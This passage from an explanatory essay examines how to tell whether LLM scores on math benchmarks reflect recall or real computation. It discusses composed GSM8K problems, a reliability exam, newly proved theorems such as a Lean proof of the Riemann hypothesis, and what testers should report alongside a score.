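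A score can also improve through recall alone. If extra training raises r from 20% to 50% and leaves c at 60%, the score rises from 68% to 80% although the model is no better at computing. Training can also have a narrow effect that is not recall of answers. In *Not All LLM Reasoners Are Created Equal* (2024), Hosseini, Sordoni and colleagues joined pairs of GSM8K problems so that the answer to the first became a number in the second. In one pair, the first problem is to find how many of 27 unicorns are female and live in Scotland, which is 6. In the second, Peter's locker has a volume of that many cubic inches and is an eighth the size of Timothy's, so Timothy's is 48 cubic inches.

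A model that solves each half 90% of the time should solve about 81% of such pairs, because it has to get both right. Many models scored lower than this calculation predicts. GPT-4o fell short by only 1.1 points and GPT-4o mini by 14.2, although they had similar scores on the original GSM8K. When Hosseini and colleagues gave Gemma 2 27B extra training on GSM8K solutions, its scores on GSM8K and on the pairs both rose at first. Between 100 and 400 training steps, its GSM8K score kept rising while its score on the pairs fell.

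Leaked answers probably don't explain the shortfall, because most models did about as well on single problems with a changed number as on the originals. Hosseini and colleagues attribute it to distraction by the extra text and to poor work on the second problem. A tester who put the two scores into the formula for r would have attributed the shortfall to recall, although there was probably little.

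### Humanity's First Exam

Google's researchers found a similar gap on questions that most people find easy. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 prompts, in 136 families of four related questions. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs in the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the prompts correctly on a single try. Their average was 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and the variants in a family.

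Kelly and colleagues define the Family Reliability Gap as the share of families a model solves when allowed several tries minus the share it solves consistently. It ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points across the 18 models. The gap resembles LiMem in form, but they interpret it as unreliability, not memorization.

We would expect much of the fall from occasional slips. A model that is right 97% of the time, with independent errors, gets all four answers right 88.5% of the time (0.97⁴). If a family required sixteen right answers, four tries at each of four prompts, the figure would be 61%. The actual average of 86% is close to the first figure and far above the second, so no large fall is left for recall to explain.

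The models are unlikely to have recalled answers to these questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new starting questions that had not leaked, and kept only those that at least one of five models got wrong at least once in four tries. Because of this selection, the scores also do not represent easy questions in general.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability* (Rojas, 2026) breaks this down into errors such as misjudging a position, direction or path in an image (31%) and miscounting objects (23%). Memory can contribute even to errors like these. For example, a model might count four legs on a picture of a five-legged dog because dogs usually have four. The published categories do not separate such cases from poor vision.

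Recall is a more plausible cause of some text errors. In the exam, 52 prompts require a model to suppress its natural response, and 32 require it to manipulate symbols by rule while ignoring their meaning. A model could easily give a familiar but wrong answer to either kind. But only 12 of the 544 prompts test general arithmetic, so the exam is weak evidence about recall in mathematics.

Its design does allow a check on later models. Google has published 112 prompts and kept the other 432 private. If a later model does much better on the public ones, exposure to them is a likely reason.

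### New theorems as evidence against recall alone

In 2026, language models solved many problems whose solutions nobody had written down, which they could not have done by recall alone. The most famous is the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about where the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, equals zero. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved it with Claude and released the proof on November 20.

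The proof is written in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the code proves exactly the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's standard library of mathematics. Dozens of people compiled the code, and several independent checking programs accepted the proof. The proof has 17 million lines, which Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, describes as likely more than all the Lean code ever written by a human. Claude cannot have recalled the whole proof, because no earlier proof of the hypothesis existed.

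*A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a number theorist's view that the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years, so the model must have recalled a great deal. As with the product law and ln(6), using recalled results does not make the derivation itself recall.

A better objection is that Claude had human help. In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the result amazing but stresses that Alpöge guided the work for months, and he doubts that current AI could have done it alone. So there is some doubt about how much of the reasoning in the proof came from Claude.

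Results that OpenAI released in October weaken that doubt. *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (Dent, 2026) reports that most came from a single prompt to a single AI agent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts 372 results, of which 63% are full solutions and 27% settle special cases. Seventy-eight are counterexamples, which a model might find by trying many candidates, but most of the results are general proofs. OpenAI also supplied a complete proof in Lean for 42% of the results.

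OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems, so the model produced results on roughly 9% of them and full solutions to about 6%. *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* (Howlett, 2026) reported in June that the best model solved six or seven of the ten research-level problems in the second batch of a test called First Proof. These rates show that c depends on the set of problems as well as the model, so it should always come with a description of the problems.

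The new proofs refute the claim that language models only recall, because one clear exception is enough, but they don't show how a model answered any particular benchmark item. A model that can prove a new theorem has almost certainly memorized ln(1) = 0, so it can answer without working it out. In the score formula, if c is 100%, the score is 100% whatever r is. For the strongest models, then, scores on easy items may contain no information about recall. The proofs are also poor evidence about small or older models such as Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, whose perfect score on logarithms still needs a separate explanation.

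### What to report with a score

A reader can judge a mathematics score much better if the tester reports:

- the range of inputs and how the tester chose them, since "logarithms" could mean nine single-digit numbers or a million decimals
- the tolerance, preferably with the score at a stricter one as well
- the number of distinct items, the number of tries at each, and whether the model could run code
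- the score on variants, with counts of the items the model got right in only one form and a control for added difficulty
- the exposure checks, including when the items became public, who has seen the private ones, and what searches or partial-prompt tests found

The tester should also check the answer key. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) examined 144 physics questions with exact answers from Humanity's Last Exam. The researchers removed 45 that did not require several steps of physical reasoning, including factual recall questions, and found that 16 of the remaining 99 reference answers were incorrect or physically impossible. A model that reasoned perfectly would lose marks on those 16. A model that matches many wrong answers in a key has more likely seen the key than made the same mistakes independently.

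Exposure is the hardest item on the list for an outsider to check, because developers want to protect their models and testers want to protect their questions. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's trial of what it calls double-blind evaluation, in cryptographically secure environments. If this works, testers could keep their questions secret from developers without asking readers to rely on a promise.

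A good report on logarithms could be quite short. A tester might write that a model without a calculator correctly answered 96% of 200 questions about whole numbers up to 1,000, and 83% of 200 questions about numbers in the same range with five decimal places. Each number appeared once, answers had to be within 0.001, and the tester generated the second set after the model's release. If the longer inputs were no harder and prevented recall, the model recalled the answers to at least 13% of the first set, and to about 76% if recall was independent of the ability to compute the answer. Even if the longer inputs were harder, 83% would still be a fair estimate of how often the model correctly computes logarithms like those in the second set.
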